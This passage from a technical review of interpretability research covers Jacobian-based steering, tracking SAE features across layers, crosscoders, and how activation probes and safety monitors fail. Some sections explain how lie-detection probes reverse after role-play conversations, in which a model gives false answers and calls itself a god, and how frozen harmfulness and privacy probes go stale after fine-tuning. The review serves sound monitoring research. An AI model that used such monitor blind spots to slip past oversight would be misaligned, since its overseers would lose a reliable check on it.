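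DMD can also mispredict the effects of interventions, because it learns only from the states that occur in its data. Suppose two entries of the state, a and b, are always equal in the data, and the next layer outputs a. DMD cannot determine which entry the layer uses, so it divides the weight equally and predicts 0.5a + 0.5b. This prediction is correct as long as a and b are equal. If a researcher adds 1 to b alone, DMD predicts that the output will increase by 0.5, but the real output stays the same. Kayal and Dashti did not intervene on their modes, so it is unknown whether their matrices produce such errors. The layer's Jacobian would give the right answer here because it is computed from the network's weights and not from correlations in the data, but in a nonlinear network it is accurate only near the state at which it is computed.

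## A local linear model around one prompt

A Jacobian is accurate only near one state, so a linear model built from Jacobians applies to only one prompt, unlike the single matrix that Kayal and Dashti fitted to a whole topic. In their March 2026 preprint *As Language Models Scale, Low-order Linear Depth Dynamics Emerge*, Nettasinghe and Joseph built such models for three sizes of GPT-2 and used them to predict the effect of adding a vector to the state at a given layer. They derived the matrices from the network itself rather than fitting them to recorded trajectories.

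### From a prompt to 32 dimensions

The state is the residual stream at the prompt's last token. Nettasinghe and Joseph run the model on the prompt, record the states of all tokens at every layer, and then hold every token except the last at its recorded values. With this "frozen context", each layer becomes a function of one vector. In GPT-2, freezing introduces no error during a single pass, because a token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so a change at the last token cannot affect the others. But it matters once the model continues the text, since later tokens attend to the altered one.

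If A_l is the Jacobian of layer l at the recorded state, a small displacement d of the last token's state follows

d(l+1) ≈ A_l d(l)

GPT-2-large has 36 layers and states of 1,280 numbers, so each Jacobian has about 1.6 million entries. To get a smaller model, the researchers first choose a direction to study. For a task such as recognising toxic comments, they average the last-token states of up to 400 toxic and 400 harmless examples at each layer, subtract one average from the other, and scale the difference to length 1 to get that layer's concept direction, v_l. The intervention adds u·v_k to the state just before layer k. The output is the concept score, which is the projection of the final state onto the last concept direction, v_L.

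They then keep 32 directions per layer. The first is the concept direction. The other 31 are the directions into which an injection spreads, which they find by applying the average Jacobians to the concept directions and following the results through the next layers (a Krylov construction). With these directions as the columns of a matrix P_l, each layer shrinks to the 32-by-32 matrix

Ā_l = P_(l+1)ᵀ A_l P_l

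The gain of layer k is the change in the concept score per unit injected there. The small model predicts it with a product of matrices:

g_k ≈ c Ā_(L−1) ⋯ Ā_(k+1) b_k

Here b_k is the injection after layer k, expressed in the 32 kept directions, and c maps the final state to the concept score.

Tracking only the concept direction can give the wrong gain, as a network with two layers and a two-entry state shows. Let the first entry be the concept direction throughout. Layer 1 turns a small change (a, b) into (a, b + 0.5a), and layer 2 turns (a, b) into (a + 0.8b, b). A push of 1 along the concept direction before layer 2 becomes (1, 0), so its gain is 1. The same push before layer 1 becomes (1, 0.5) and then (1.4, 0.5), so its gain is 1.4. A model that kept only the first entry would predict a gain of 1 in both cases, because it would leave out the 0.4 that passes through the second entry.

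### How well it predicts the gains

Nettasinghe and Joseph tested this on ten classification tasks, including the sentiment of reviews, toxic comments, and irony and hate speech in tweets. They computed the predicted gains on one set of prompts and measured the real ones on another, by adding and subtracting 0.1·v_k before each layer and running the full network. In GPT-2-large, the predicted and measured gains ranked the layers almost identically, with a Spearman correlation of 0.99 or 1.00 on every task they plotted. The best layer differed between tasks. In some, the gain rose almost steadily toward the end of the network, and in others it had a broad plateau in the middle and late layers, so always steering at the last layer would be a poor rule.

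By the chain rule, the product of the full Jacobians gives the exact gain for a small enough push in any smooth network, however nonlinear, so these correlations do not show that GPT-2-large is nearly linear. The experiment does show that 32 of the 1,280 directions carry most of the effect, and that the average gains are similar for different prompts from the same task. The first result is more interesting. Accuracy levelled off as the researchers added directions, and it was worse when they filled up the 32 with random ones. Agreement also stayed high over a wide range of push sizes, up to 0.5 at most, but the researchers do not say how large such a push is compared with the state.

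The comparison is also more lenient than it looks. Both curves are averages over many prompts, so errors on single prompts can cancel. If the true gain were 1 for half of the prompts and 3 for the rest, a model that swapped the two groups would still predict the right average. The published test therefore doesn't check whether the model describes a single prompt correctly, as it is supposed to. Correlation also ignores scale, so predictions that were double the true values at every layer would still give a correlation of 1.

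Nettasinghe and Joseph do not report an identity baseline, which would help here too. If the remaining layers passed a push on unchanged, the gain at layer k would be v_k · v_L, the cosine similarity between the concept direction at that layer and at the final layer. This similarity probably rises with depth, as some of the measured curves do, so it might already order the layers fairly well.

One backward pass through the network, of the kind used in training, also gives the exact gains, with less computation. It produces the gradient of the concept score with respect to the state at every layer, and the dot product of that gradient with v_k is the gain. Anyone who has the weights and only wants to know where to push doesn't need the small model. The small model is useful as a summary of how the effect travels through the layers.

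### The cheapest way to push

Once we know the gains, we can spread an intervention over several layers. If h is the vector of gains and u is the vector of amounts injected at each layer, the total shift in the score is h · u, because effects add in a linear model. Nettasinghe and Joseph define the energy of the intervention as the sum of the squared amounts, ‖u‖², and look for the smallest energy that produces a shift Δ.

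The dot product of two vectors is at most the product of their lengths, so Δ ≤ ‖h‖ ‖u‖. The energy therefore cannot be lower than Δ²/‖h‖². It reaches this minimum only when u points in the same direction as h, which means

u = Δ h / ‖h‖²

Each layer should get a push in proportion to its gain. Suppose two layers have gains of 3 and 4 and we want a shift of 5. Then ‖h‖² = 3² + 4² = 25, and the best pushes are 0.6 and 0.8, which give 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5.

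| Where to push | Amounts | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to the gains | (0.6, 0.8) | 1.00 |
| Equally at both layers | (0.714, 0.714) | 1.02 |
| Second layer only | (0, 1.25) | 1.56 |
| First layer only | (1.67, 0) | 2.78 |

Equal injection is almost as good here because the gains are similar. In general, it needs 1 + (s/m)² times the minimum energy, where m is the mean of the gains and s is their standard deviation. In GPT-2-large, equal injection at all layers often took two to five times as much energy as the proportional rule. If the linear model holds at these push sizes, the gains must vary widely across layers, with a standard deviation one to two times their mean. Pushing only at the last layer often took about ten times as much energy as the proportional rule.

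The researchers ran these comparisons in the full network, which makes them better evidence than the formula alone. But they used the small model only to set the proportions between layers, then increased the overall strength until the score reached its target. The energy savings therefore do not test whether the small model predicts the size of an effect.

Minimizing energy also does not necessarily minimize disturbance, because the energy counts a push of length 1 equally at every layer. In many models the states get longer with depth, so the same push becomes relatively smaller. If the state in the toy example were twice as long at the second layer and we measured each push relative to it, the best amounts would be about 0.21 and 1.10 instead of 0.6 and 0.8. The target is also an internal score, and Nettasinghe and Joseph do not report whether the generated text became more or less toxic,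 or whether it stayed fluent.

### Do larger models allow a better approximation?

The evidence for the claim in the paper's title comes from three models. The next table shows average agreement across all tasks and three random seeds, with 32 dimensions in every case.

| Model | Layers | Numbers per state | Spearman | Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 12 | 768 | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| GPT-2-medium | 24 | 1,024 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
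| GPT-2-large | 36 | 1,280 | 0.995 | 0.997 |

Surprisingly, the same 32 dimensions work much better in a wider and deeper network. But most of the improvement occurs between the medium and large models, and it does not hold for every task. All three models come from one family released in 2019, and the largest has only 774 million parameters. Nettasinghe and Joseph suggest that wider states make the Jacobians more stable and the concept directions cleaner, but they did not test this.

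Part of the trend might come from the number of layers. If the model ordered the layers by gain perfectly, except that it put the layer with the lowest gain first, the Spearman correlation would drop to 0.54 with 12 layers but only to 0.84 with 36. Neighbouring layers in a deep network also tend to have similar gains, which gives smoother curves. Comparing networks of equal depth and different width would be fairer.

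The result also concerns only one chosen direction per task, so a better prediction for the toxicity direction does not mean that a larger model is easier to approximate as a whole. The small model leaves out the other 1,248 dimensions of GPT-2-large.

### Steering newer models with Jacobians

Nobody seems to have repeated the size comparison on a newer model family. The closest work is an April 2026 preprint, *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, in which Skifstad, Yang and Chou asked whether a linear model needs the prompt's own Jacobians. They computed each layer's Jacobian in Gemma-2-2B for 50 inputs and compared the output directions that each matrix stretches most. Their similarity score is 1 when these directions and their strengths match. It reached about 0.8 in the early and late layers but was lower in the middle layers, where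 it was around 0.5 for prompts about the same concept.

A score of 0.5 leaves a lot of room for error, but Skifstad and colleagues found that they could steer a model with one set of Jacobians for all prompts. They compute the Jacobians around the average states of examples with the desired property, then use the linear quadratic regulator, a standard method from control engineering, to work out how strongly to push at each layer. As the model generates text, they project the current state onto the concept direction at every layer, compare the result with a target, and push the state in proportion to the difference.

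The table shows the percentage of continuations that a classifier rated as toxic, for prompts chosen to provoke toxic text. The middle column shows results for a simpler controller that has the same targets but does not use Jacobians.

| Model | No steering | Feedback only | Feedback and Jacobians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 4.16 | 0.80 | 0.18 |
| Llama-3-8B | 5.14 | 0.66 | 0.12 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 3.26 | 0.60 | 0.12 |
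| Qwen2.5-32B | 3.72 | 0.28 | 0.22 |

These are changes in what the models write rather than in an internal score. The Jacobians seem to help in the three smaller models, while the difference in the largest is within the variation between runs. Part of the advantage in the smaller models may come from steering harder, since their texts steered with Jacobians also had a slightly higher perplexity under a separate language model. Steering can also reduce performance on other tasks. When the researchers steered Qwen2.5-32B toward truthful answers, a combined score for truth and informativeness rose from 55% to 85%, but accuracy on the MMLU knowledge test fell from 83% to 75%.

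Good steering doesn't require accurate forecasts, because the controller measures the state again at every layer and can correct earlier errors. Skifstad and colleagues also derived an upper bound on the tracking error, which held in ten test runs on Gemma-2-2B. But they estimated the bound's constants from the largest linearisation errors in sampled runs, so the result is little evidence of how small those errors are. They steered eight models with 1 to 70 billion parameters but did not measure whether the approximation improves with model size.

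Both methods push only the last token in the experiments described here. *Mean-field Token Steering* (2026) treats the more general problem of moving the whole distribution of tokens from one arrangement to another with the least effort, in an idealised transformer with continuous depth. Its solution is also a feedback rule, but it acts throughout the network's depth. The paper leaves open how well pushes at a few separate layers could approximate this rule.

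### Are the layers' Jacobians aligned?

A small set of directions is more likely to be enough if successive layers act on similar directions. Aubry, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Block Coupling and its Correlation with Generalization in LLMs*, looked for this in more than 30 open models. They took the Jacobian of each layer's update, leaving out the part that carries the old state forward. A singular value decomposition splits this matrix into input directions, each paired with the output direction the layer sends it to and a stretch factor. Two layers are "coupled" if the pairs with the largest stretch factors match.

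Layers were coupled in trained models but not in untrained ones. In Pythia-6.9B and Pythia-12B, the coupling grew throughout training and became strongest between neighbouring layers. Token paths were also straighter in trained models. Aubry and colleagues measured this by giving every step the same length and dividing the length of the path by the distance between its ends. The ratio averaged 4.25 in trained models and 6.54 in untrained ones.

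Models with more coupling also did better on benchmarks (R² = 0.8), and coupling correlated with the scores more strongly than parameter count did. The models differ in their training data and much else, so this doesn't show that coupling improves performance. But it suggests that the GPT-2 result may also mean that the regularity of the Jacobians depends more on how well a model has learned than on its size.

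Farid's measurements on the smallest Pythia models seem to point the other way. Besides the exponents of the single layers and of the whole stack, he computed a coherence

κ = ln(largest stretch by the whole stack) / sum of ln(largest stretch by each layer)

κ is 1 if each layer maps the direction it stretches most onto the direction the next layer stretches most. It is 0 for the pair of layers that cancel each other out. In Pythia-70M, κ was 0.67 before training and 0.36 at the end. In Pythia-160M, it fell from 0.52 to 0.22. Over the same period, the average exponent of the single layers, after subtracting the growth of the state, rose from 0.59 to 2.17, while the exponent of the whole stack rose only from 0.45 to 0.58. So the layers stretched differences more, but their most stretched directions lined up less.

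Part of the explanation is that the two studies measured different quantities on different models.

| | Aubry and colleagues | Farid |
|---|---|---|
| Jacobian | the layer's update only | the whole layer, including the old state |
| Tokens | one token's effect on itself or on another | all 16 tokens together |
| Directions | ten, or a tenth of all dimensions | the single most stretched |
| Models followed through training | Pythia-6.9B and 12B | Pythia-70M and 160M |

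The most important difference is that coupling compares one layer's input directions with another's, and its output directions with the other's output directions, while coherence depends on whether one layer's output direction matches the next layer's input direction.

A network can therefore have perfect coupling and low coherence. Suppose each of six layers turns a small change (a, b) into (a + 10b, b). All the updates are identical, so the coupling is perfect. Each layer can stretch a change about tenfold, but b never grows, so every layer adds the same 10b. Together, the six layers can stretch a change only about sixtyfold, rather than the roughly millionfold they could if the stretching compounded. This gives κ ≈ 0.30, not far from the 0.36 that Farid found in the trained six-layer model.

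The measurements are therefore compatible, but Farid's conflict with a simplified model that Aubry and colleagues use to explain why states grow exponentially with depth. That model assumes that each layer's output directions are also its input directions, so the stretching would compound from layer to layer and κ would be close to 1. Larger models might come closer to this than the two Farid tested. Computing both quantities on the same checkpoints would settle the question.

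Neither quantity gives the gain of a particular injection, because a concept direction may grow much less than the most stretched direction, or may rotate into directions that the concept score does not measure.

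## Following features across layers and through a conversation

A concept direction can rotate from layer to layer, so Nettasinghe and Joseph computed a new one at every layer from labelled examples. SAEs provide thousands of directions per layer without labels, but researchers usually train a separate SAE for each layer, so feature 500 at layer 5 is unrelated to feature 500 at layer 6. To follow a feature through the network, we have to decide which feature at the next layer continues it. We can look for one that is active on the same tokens or one that points in the same direction, but the two methods don't always give the same match.

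### Matching features by their activity

In *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024) ran 10 million tokens through GPT-2 small and its SAEs, which have 24,576 features per layer, and correlated the activity of every feature with that of every feature one layer later. They call a feature "passed through" if its correlation with some feature at the next layer is at least 0.95. Otherwise, the feature has disappeared. A feature is new if no feature at the previous layer correlates with it that strongly.

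A feature for panic persisted through the first six layers. But at each layer, more than half of the features disappeared and more than half were new, and both shares rose to 80% in the later layers.

The threshold is strict, however. Suppose a rare feature responds with equal strength to every occurrence of the word "evidence", and its successor responds to only nine tenths of those occurrences. Their correlation is about √0.9 = 0.949, so the first feature counts as vanished and the second as new. If a feature splits into two equal halves, each half correlates with the original at only about √0.5 = 0.71. Some of the features counted as vanished had therefore probably specialised, split or merged.

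The researchers found examples of these changes but did not report how common they are. One feature at layer 2 responded to "evidence" in court cases, economics and science, and a related feature at layer 4 specialised in court evidence. To find combinations of features, they measured how often an earlier feature was active when a later one was. A layer 2 feature for Estonia resembled a logical AND of two layer 1 features, one for places in the Baltic region and one for names connected with Estonia, because both were active almost every time it was.

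A feature could also seem to vanish because the next layer's SAE failed to learn it. Its direction should then show up in the part of the state that this SAE leaves unexplained. Balcells and colleagues found no sign of it there, but they searched along the feature's direction from the earlier layer, so they would have missed a feature whose direction had changed.

### Matching features by their direction

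Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024), in *Mechanistic Permutability*, matched features without running any text through the model. They paired each feature at one layer with exactly one at the next, choosing the pairs that minimized the total squared distance between their SAE weights. Their SAEs, trained on Gemma 2 2B, switch a feature on only when its activation exceeds a learned threshold. Because these thresholds grow with depth, as the states do, the researchers multiplied each feature's direction by its threshold before matching, so that its length reflected the feature's typical size. This improved the matches.

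A language model checked the pairs by comparing written descriptions of the paired features. Almost no pairs had the same meaning in the early layers, but the share increased after layer 10. From there, features stayed recognisably similar to their partners for about five layers.

The poor matches in the early layers may have more to do with the SAEs than with the network. The average number of active features per token was 141 at layer 2, 59 at layer 3 and 125 at layer 4, and SAEs with more similar averages gave better matches. One-to-one matching also assigns a partner to every feature, even if the next layer has no similar feature.

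Balagansky and colleagues also tested whether the matches could replace a layer. They encoded the state before it, replaced each active feature with its partner, and rebuilt the next state from the partners' directions. After layer 10, this did little damage to the model's predictions. But a version of the identity baseline, which rebuilds the state from the old directions, did better in the early layers and about as well in later ones. So the test doesn't show that the partners' directions describe the next layer better than the old ones do.

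Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, dropped the one-to-one rule and asked where each feature comes from. For each feature in the residual stream, they found the most similar direction in the previous layer's stream, in the attention output and in the MLP output. If only the previous layer's stream has a close match, the current layer probably passed the feature on. A match only in the attention or MLP output suggests that the current layer created the feature, and a match in the previous layer's stream as well suggests that it modified an existing one.

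They then checked which of the matched features were active on the same token. Across all layers of Gemma 2 2B, the largest group of features had no active match. After layer 18, fewer features came from the MLP alone and more from the earlier residual stream, so the last layers seem to create fewer new features.

This is the opposite of the trend in GPT-2 small, where the fewest features persisted in the later layers. The models and SAEs differ, and requiring a correlation of 0.95 is much stricter than requiring the most similar direction and activity on the same token. The share of features that persist therefore depends heavily on how persistence is defined.

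### Intervening on matched features

If a match is causal, removing the earlier feature should weaken the later one. Laptev and colleagues tested this at layers 6, 12 and 18 by subtracting a matched feature's contribution and checking whether the later feature switched off. It did so much more often when they removed the closest match than when they removed one chosen at random from the five closest. When a feature had active matches in both the residual stream and the MLP or attention output, they usually had to remove all of the matches to switch it off.

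In GPT-2 small, correlation was only weakly related to causal effect. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) shows a similar gap for features matched between two SAEs trained on the same layer of DINOv2 from different random starts. At layer 6, 208 of 512 strong matches failed an ablation test, which removes features to measure their effects. None of 4,608 randomly rearranged pairs passed. Matching is therefore clearly better than chance, but a close match does not guarantee that two features do the same thing.

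Laptev and colleagues also used their matches to steer Gemma 2 2B away from physics. They chose ten features for subjects such as dark matter and quantum theory, traced related features through the layers, and had the model continue a sentence about the biggest problem in theoretical physics. Another language model scored the continuations for topic and coherence. Weakening the features at all layers up to a chosen one worked better than weakening those at a single layer, and the result depended less on exactly how much they were weakened. When the researchers instead promoted themes such as weddings or religion, acting on several layers usually made the theme stronger but could make the text less coherent.

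The multi-layer method changes more features in total, which may account for part of its advantage. Tracing features can also help explain side effects. In earlier work, strongly activating a feature for London made the model write about fashion. Laptev and colleagues found that the related features in earlier layers were about fashion.

### Small turns can add up

Slow drift is hard to notice when we compare only neighbouring layers. Suppose a feature's direction turns by 5 degrees at every layer, always in the same plane. Its cosine similarity with the previous layer's direction is cos 5° ≈ 0.996, so every match looks nearly perfect, but after 18 layers the direction is at right angles to where it started.

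The total rotation depends on whether the turns continue in the same direction. If each 5° turn goes in a random direction in a high-dimensional space, the average cosine similarity with the original after k layers is (cos 5°)ᵏ.

| Layers | Cosine with the original, turns in one plane | Average cosine, random turns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.996 | 0.996 |
| 6 | 0.866 | 0.977 |
| 12 | 0.500 | 0.955 |
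| 18 | 0.000 | 0.934 |

Only a direct comparison with the starting layer can distinguish the two columns. Balagansky and colleagues made a related comparison by chaining matches across several layers and checking the result against direct matches. The chained matches worked fairly well for nearby layers but got worse as the layers got farther apart.

Suppose again that a monitor raises an alarm when its reading exceeds 3 and the feature has strength 4, but the monitor now reads later layers. If the feature's direction turns in one plane, a probe from the starting layer would read 3.06 after eight layers and 2.83 after nine, so the monitor would miss the feature from the ninth layer on. A monitor that always reads its original layer avoids this problem.

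### Crosscoders

Instead of training separate SAEs and matching their features afterwards, researchers can train a single dictionary for all layers. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, an Anthropic research note that they label preliminary, call this a crosscoder. It reads a token's states at all layers, computes one list of feature activations f, and rebuilds every state from that list:

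f = ReLU( Σ_l E_l h(l) + b )

ĥ(l) = D_l f + b_l

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The encoder matrix E_l reads layer l, and the decoder matrix D_l contains a direction for each feature at that layer. A feature therefore has one activation per token but a separate direction at every layer. Training minimises

Σ_l ‖h(l) − ĥ(l)‖² + Σ_i f_i Σ_l ‖d_(l,i)‖

where d_(l,i) is the direction of feature i at layer l. The first term penalises reconstruction errors, and the second keeps the number of active features small. The crosscoder identifies a feature by the inputs that activate it, so its direction is free to change with depth.

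Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder on all the layers of an 18-layer model. With the same total number of features, it had a lower loss than separate SAEs, which suggests that the layers share much of their structure. But the crosscoder needed about twice as much computation as the SAEs to reach a given loss.

Most features' decoder vectors were longest at one layer and shrank before and after it, often so gradually that they remained substantial across most of the network. Their directions were much more stable than chance would predict but still drifted considerably, even between layers where the feature stayed strong. One feature persisted through the whole model while its direction changed rapidly. The note plots individual features but gives no average angle per layer, so we cannot tell how realistic 5 degrees is.

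Lindsey and colleagues also trained a crosscoder on the states before an MLP and on the MLP's output. Features that appeared in both had slightly similar directions on average, but the similarity varied widely. They suggest that MLPs copy many features onto new directions, which would explain some of the drift.

A feature's direction can change between layers without making a probe from the earlier layer fail. Suppose an active feature contributes (4, 0) to the state, and a later layer copies it by adding (0, 4). The feature's direction has turned by 45 degrees, but a probe that reads the first entry still gives 4. If the layer had instead left the feature at (2, 2), the angle would be the same but the probe would give 2. Anyone who wants to reuse a probe should therefore measure how much of the feature remains along its old direction, as well as the angle.

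### Which layers a crosscoder really uses

Long decoder directions at many layers suggest that a crosscoder feature spans those layers, but they do not show which layers determine its activation. Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026), in *fmxcoders*, a preprint, measured the two separately. They trained crosscoders on eight middle layers of GPT-2 small, Pythia-410M, Pythia-1.4B and Gemma 2 2B, and defined a feature's coherence as

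coherence = (s_1 + s_2 + … + s_8) / (largest s_l)

This is 1 if only one layer matters and 8 if all matter equally. For "norm coherence", s_l is the length of the feature's decoder direction at layer l. For "functional coherence", s_l is the average relative change in the feature's activation when the researchers set layer l's state to zero in the crosscoder's input.

For example, if a feature has equally long decoder directions at all eight layers, its norm coherence is 8. If hiding one layer changes its activation by 80% and hiding any other layer changes it by 10%, its functional coherence is (0.8 + 7 × 0.1)/0.8, or about 1.9. The trained crosscoders were similar. On Pythia-410M, average norm coherence was above 7 and average functional coherence was about 2.

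Demou and colleagues blame two properties of the standard design. Each layer has its own independent weights, and nothing in the training objective discourages a feature from relying on a single layer. Their fmxcoder changes both. It builds the weights for all layers from a smaller set of shared factors, and during training it hides each layer's state with 5% probability but still requires the model to reconstruct every state. Sharing weights alone left functional coherence at about 2. Adding masking doubled it, which is partly expected because masking trains the model on the same disturbance that the measure applies.

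The next table shows how well single features identify classes such as a text's topic or programming language. The scores are F1 values averaged over six tasks, in percent. F1 is high only if a feature identifies most members of a class with few false positives.

| Model | Separate SAEs | Crosscoder | fmxcoder without masking | fmxcoder with masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 65.7 | 67.6 | 78.3 | 73.5 |
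| Pythia-410M | 65.0 | 47.4 | 74.3 | 68.1 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 64.6 | 47.0 | 78.4 | 71.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 64.8 | 51.2 | 81.9 | 73.0 |

Both versions did better than separate SAEs and ordinary crosscoders, and their reconstruction error was roughly 25% to 50% lower than the crosscoders'. But the version without masking scored highest on every model, even though its features still depended on only about two layers in Pythia-410M. The improvement in classification therefore seems to come from the shared weights rather than from features that use more layers.

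Masking may still help find more meaningful features. In the masked fmxcoder for Gemma 2 2B, a feature for US states and cities had a functional coherence of 6.9, while a feature for digits had 1.0. A language model classified 3,319 of the fmxcoder's features as representing a concept, compared with 405 of the ordinary crosscoder's. The researchers caution that its classifications are not always reliable, and they trained each version only once.

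A feature with low functional coherence can still exist at more than two layers. Neighbouring states are so similar that a crosscoder can read a feature at one layer and predict it at the others. This makes the evidence on drift harder to interpret. If a crosscoder feature depends only on layer 9, its direction at layer 15 represents whatever tends to be there when the feature is active at layer 9. That could be the same feature in a new direction or a different feature that usually follows from it. Demou and colleagues did not test Anthropic's crosscoder, which used a different method to enforce sparsity, so it is unclear how far this objection applies to the drift Lindsey and colleagues plotted.

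### When a conversation changes what a probe reads

A direction can also become unreliable at a fixed layer as a conversation continues. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied this mainly in Gemma 3 27B, with yes-or-no questions. They gave the model each question with both possible answers, recorded the state at the answer token, and trained a linear probe to distinguish factual answers from false ones. The training questions covered basic science and the model's identity.

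For each question, they subtracted the probe's score for the false answer from its score for the factual one, then added up the differences over all questions. This margin is positive when the probe tends to score factual answers higher than false ones, and negative in the opposite case.

A short exchange reversed the margin measured by a probe trained on questions without any earlier conversation. In the exchange, the user declared that it was "opposite day", and two examples of reversed answers followed. The researchers concluded that this probe might be detecting the answer the model was supposed to give. They then trained a second probe on questions both with and without the opposite-day exchange, so that it had to identify factual answers in both.

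They then replayed two conversations written in advance. In one, the model discussed its own consciousness. In the other, it described the spiritual power of chakras and eventually called itself a god. The second probe still ranked the factual answers to general questions higher, but its margin became negative for questions about the conversation's topic. The model's own answers changed similarly, and the table gives the percentage it answered correctly.

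| Questions | No earlier conversation | After consciousness | After chakras |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0 | 95.0 | 95.0 |
| Model identity | 90.0 | 86.7 | 63.3 |
| Consciousness | 86.4 | 36.4 | – |
| Chakras | 77.8 | – | 0 |

A lie-detection probe is most useful when the model gives a false answer, but here the probe tended to fail in those cases. Testing it on general facts during the conversation would not have revealed the problem, because it still worked on those.

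The reversal seems to depend on the role the model plays. In a script where two copies of the model argued about whether they were conscious, the margin switched back and forth with the speaker. A science fiction story had a much weaker effect than the conversations. Asking the model to review its claims about chakras moved the margin partway back. Results were similar when Gemma wrote its own replies in the consciousness conversation, so the reversal does not require a script written by another model.

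Larger models were affected more. The reversal was somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, and the 4-billion version changed little, perhaps because it follows context less well. In Qwen3 14B, the researchers reproduced only the opposite-day result. That model answered the consciousness questions at chance level even without a conversation, so the longer test had no reliable starting point. These results come from one preprint with a small number of conversations.

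The effect of steering could also reverse. The researchers tested this with a different direction, taken from the token before the answer, that normally pushed the model toward "yes". Steering along it made "no" more likely after the chakras conversation but had its usual effect after the consciousness conversation. The gain of a direction can therefore change sign with the context, so average gains from short prompts, like those Nettasinghe and Joseph computed, may not hold in a long conversation.

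### Has the direction changed its meaning?

A probe can reverse even if no direction has changed its meaning. Suppose one entry of the state is 1 for a true answer and −1 for a false one, and another is 1 for an answer that fits the model's role and −1 for one that does not. Without role play, true answers fit the role, so the two entries are always equal and a probe might add them, giving 2 for true answers and −2 for false ones. During the chakras conversation, false answers fit the role. If the role entry also doubles in size, a true answer has the entries (1, −2) and the probe gives −1, while a false answer has the entries (−1, 2) and the probe gives 1.

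The second probe also reversed, although training it on opposite day should have prevented this, because the two entries then disagree and the probe has to rely on the first. Either playing a character affects the state differently from following an instruction to give opposite answers, or the model does not keep a separate record of the truth while it plays the role. Researchers could test this by training a new probe during the conversation on both general and topic-related questions. The role favours true answers to general questions and false answers to topic-related ones, so the probe could succeed on held-out questions only by using information about the truth.

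Ordinary SAEs have a similar weakness because they encode each token separately. Shuffling the recorded states from a conversation would not change the SAE's training loss. Lampinen and colleagues point out that researchers usually assume an SAE feature keeps its meaning throughout a text. They cite *Priors in Time* (Lubana et al., 2025), which argues that the main interpretability methods neglect how representations change with context. An SAE that also used earlier states could, in principle, separate the current role from the truth of an answer. But it could find a stable feature for truth only if the model still represents the truth separately while it plays the role.

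## Frozen monitors after a model update

The chakras conversation reversed a probe even though the model's weights never changed. Developers also change the weights, for example by compressing a model to make it cheaper to run or by fine-tuning it for a new task. A monitor trained on the old version then receives activations from the new one, and researchers call it stale if it loses accuracy as a result. Nearly all the evidence on stale monitors dates from 2026, and most of it comes from preprints on open models with at most 32 billion parameters.

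### A benchmark of frozen probes

The broadest test is *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026), a single-author preprint from June. Duan trained linear probes on two chat models, Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and applied them unchanged to updated versions. Harmfulness probes detect harmful requests, and privacy probes detect personal information. Refusal probes separate unsafe requests from safe ones that only sound alarming, using the XSTest test set. High-stakes probes separate serious situations from trivial ones in texts that Duan generated from templates.

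Each probe uses the residual stream at the prompt's last token from one of six layers between 4 and 24. Duan trained five probes for every combination of model, property and layer, each on a different random sample of the training data.

Five of the twelve updates were forms of quantisation, which stores a model's numbers with fewer bits. The other seven used LoRA, a lightweight kind of fine-tuning that freezes the weights and trains small matrices to add to them. Duan trained LoRA matrices on three tasks: following general instructions, refusing harmful requests and removing personal information from text. Each of these three updates also has a "merged" version, in which the matrices become a permanent part of the weights. The last update used QLoRA, which trains the added matrices on top of a quantised model, and its task was refusal.

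All combinations would give 2,880 cells, but three quantised versions were unavailable for Gemma, which left 2,520. For each cell, Duan compared the probe's AUC before and after the update. AUC is the same measure as AUROC in the prompt-injection test, here calculated from the probe's scores. If two harmful prompts score 5 and 2 and two harmless ones score 3 and 1, the harmful prompt scores higher in three of the four harmful-harmless pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Duan calls a fall of 0.05 or more a big drop and counts a probe as unusable if its AUC after the update is below 0.70.

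| Update | Cells | Median change in AUC | Big drops | AUC below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation to 8 or 4 bits (INT8, NF4) | 480 | −0.002 | 1.46% | 0% |
| Quantisation of weights only (GPTQ, AWQ) | 240 | −0.006 | 3.33% | 0% |
| Quantisation of weights and activations | 120 | −0.006 | 0.83% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.33% | 13.75% |
| Merged LoRA | 720 | −0.038 | 43.19% | 13.75% |
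| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.75% | 13.75% |

Duan's explanation is that quantisation methods are designed to preserve what the model computes, while fine-tuning has no such constraint. The contrast holds in both models. With any cutoff between 0.03 and 0.07, quantisation caused big drops in fewer than 7% of cells, while every kind of fine-tuning caused them in more than 35%.

The monitored property mattered just as much. Big drops occurred in 57% of the privacy cells, 36% of the harmfulness cells, 21% of the high-stakes cells and 8% of the refusal cells. These rates understate the risk from fine-tuning because a third of the cells are quantisation cells, which had only 16 of the 768 big drops. Among the fine-tuning cells, at least 82% of those for privacy and at most 12% of those for refusal had a big drop.

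Duan suggests that personal information is a fine detail of the text, and that the model may store such details in directions that fine-tuning easily displaces. Two of the seven fine-tuned versions also handle personal information differently from the original model. But fine-tuning a model to refuse harmful requests did little damage to the refusal probes, so changing a behaviour does not always ruin the related monitor.

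The table has far fewer independent observations than cells. LoRA and merged LoRA are almost the same computation, and their big drops occurred in nearly the same cells. The five probes in each group share most of their training data. That leaves four distinct fine-tunes per model. Duan trained the refusal LoRA with three random seeds and got similar results, so a single unlucky run does not explain the damage. The higher rate for QLoRA is harder to interpret because QLoRA was used only for refusal training, while the LoRA rows average over three tasks. A comparison with the refusal LoRA alone would show how much the quantised base contributes.

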